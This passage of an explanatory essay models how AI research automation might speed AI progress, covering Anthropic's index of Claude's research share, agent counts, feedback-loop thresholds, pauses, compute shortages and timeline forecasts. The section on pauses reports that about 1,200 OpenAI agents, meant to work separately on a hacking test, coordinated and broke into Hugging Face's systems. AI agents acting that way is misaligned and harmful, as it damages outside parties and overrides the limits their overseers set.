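Their second model counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest AI system. Those systems grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. In this model, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. The next table applies each possibility to the example of ten times as many researchers, with λ at 0.5 and no extra computing power for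 experiments.

| How much experiments matter | Speed of discovery |
|---|---|
| Computing power is never scarce | 3.2 times |
| Researchers and computing power matter equally | 1.8 times |
| Each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments | no change |

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second model could be badly wrong if it changed.

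What researchers can learn from small experiments may matter more. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. According to the online summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could keep speeding them up. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also make the largest systems more powerful, so an experiment that keeps up with those systems uses as much computing power as before. Experiments that use less computing power help only if what researchers learn at the old scale is still true at the new one.

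Guesses by people close to the work differ too. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would require making its staff around forty times as productive, a gain about ten times as large as it has observed. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If the effect follows a power law, Greenblatt's guess implies that making researchers ten times as fast would speed up progress about 2.7-fold, and Anthropic's implies about 1.5-fold. Hiring ten times as many researchers would probably help less, because some research steps must happen one after another.

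### What AI does at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own system, Claude. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

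Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The rise since February is too large for modest rating errors to explain. The 26% figure is less certain, because copies of one model may make the same mistake about what leading a task involves.

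The share of research tasks that AI can do also differs from the share of progress it contributes. If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks and gave no help with the rest, then by the formula above, even unlimited computing power would raise research effort only about 2.2-fold. The true limit is higher because Claude does help with most of the rest, but the calculation shows why a rapid rise in the index need not bring an equally rapid rise in the pace of research.

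The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building an AI system into engineering and research, and more code mainly speeds up the engineering. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of its model Claude Mythos Preview with those of human researchers. The model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025.

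### Why 30,000 agents are not 30,000 researchers

Raj also reports that about 30,000 AI agents, copies of Claude that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. If they work around the clock, they put in as many hours as 90,000 people on eight-hour days, but that doesn't mean Anthropic gained the output of 90,000 researchers.

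One reason is that an agent may spend much of its time repairing its own mistakes, repeating another agent's test or waiting for a person to approve its work. All the agents also run on a few closely related models, so they may propose similar ideas and miss the same errors. The experiments on partly connected groups suggest that this similarity would make a large workforce less inventive than its size implies.

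Converting a number of AI agents into a number of researchers requires knowing how much useful work each agent does. Chan and colleagues do this conversion for a future in which AI matches human experts. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a limit of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

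With λ at 0.5, that hundredfold range becomes a tenfold range in the speed of discovery, and so in the remaining time. The calculation also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If it needed ten times as much, there would be a tenth as many researchers.

OpenAI's figures show the same problem over time. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the useful research workforce had grown that much, a λ of 0.5 would have made discovery ten times as fast. More likely, the share started very low, at a company whose human staff still did most of the research.

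### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting researchers and ask how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three factors, whose product must be above 1:

return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

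They set the first factor at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5, so the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. This means that a new model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

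The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and making one task four times as fast doesn't make research as a whole four times as productive, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But the 15% threshold is based on software efficiency tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers improvements at every stage of development. That rate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Whether the threshold is met therefore depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which was also the largest single source of uncertainty in the simulations.

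AI progress has sped up, but mostly for a reason other than AIs doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, long before Claude led any noticeable share of Anthropic's research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method thus nearly doubled the pace of progress, and forecasters who only counted researchers would have had no reason to expect the speedup that year.

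### Pauses and shortages

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test of their hacking skills. Instead, they coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some of its training. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks.

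If every AI developer stopped all research for two weeks and then carried on as before, an intelligence explosion would be delayed by two weeks. A partial pause at one company would delay it by less, because the company's researchers can work on other things and its rivals continue. The incident may affect the date more through the rules and habits it leads to. If AI agents need slower and more careful supervision, each gets less research done for as long as that lasts.

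In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected new rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to find ways to manage the speed of AI development. A slowdown that halved the pace of progress for two years would delay an intelligence explosion by one year, provided nobody kept going at full speed.

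Such reactions to a forecast could delay an explosion or hasten it, since evidence that one is close could persuade governments to slow it down or a company to hurry to reach it first.

Shortages of chips and power limit the number of AI researchers for as long as they last, so they differ from a short pause much as a lasting loss of knowledge differs from a plague. In the first table, a lasting loss of half the AI researchers delays the blow-up by 20 months if λ is 0.5 and by 31 months if it is 1.40. But the delay can be much shorter if the total supply of chips is still growing. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, so a shortage that left it at half its expected level would put the industry only about seven months behind, as long as growth then continued at the old rate.

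Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to a May 2026 finding summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Each cancelled project leaves less computing capacity for AI researchers, though the developer may build the data centre elsewhere.

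A company also chooses how to divide its chips among serving customers, training new systems and running AI researchers, and what those researchers work on. Raj reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. If a company moved half of its AI researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer, that would affect the date as much as losing half of them, unless the safety work also made AI more capable.

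AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. The number of AI researchers therefore depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn. A financial crisis could reduce that number within months, even if no knowledge were lost.

### How forecasts compare with these delays

Forecasters are predicting different events, so their dates can't be compared directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a survey on whether AI progress would speed up. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines the growth of computing power with better software, would grow three times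 as fast by 2029. Experts put it at 20% and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 8%. These estimates are compatible with Clark's forecast, which is about what AI can do, because a system that could build its own successor might still take as long as people do to build each one.

Chan and colleagues mention a third kind of forecast, which extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR measures length by how long a task would take a skilled person. According to some tentative extrapolations, AI systems would be able to complete research projects of several months in mid-2028. This kind of forecast does not estimate r, so progress could still fade after AI reaches that level.

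The date also depends heavily on which part of the record a forecaster extends. The length of tasks that AI can complete at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, is five doublings away. Those doublings would take until the summer of 2027 at three months each, or until the spring of 2029 at seven months each. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR says that 16 hours is near the upper end of what it can measure with its current tasks.

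A single new measurement can therefore move a forecast by more than a year. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The 20-month gap between the two extrapolations is much longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, and longer than the delay from two years at half speed. Only a lasting loss of computing power, or an agreement that held for several years, would cause a delay clearly longer than that gap.
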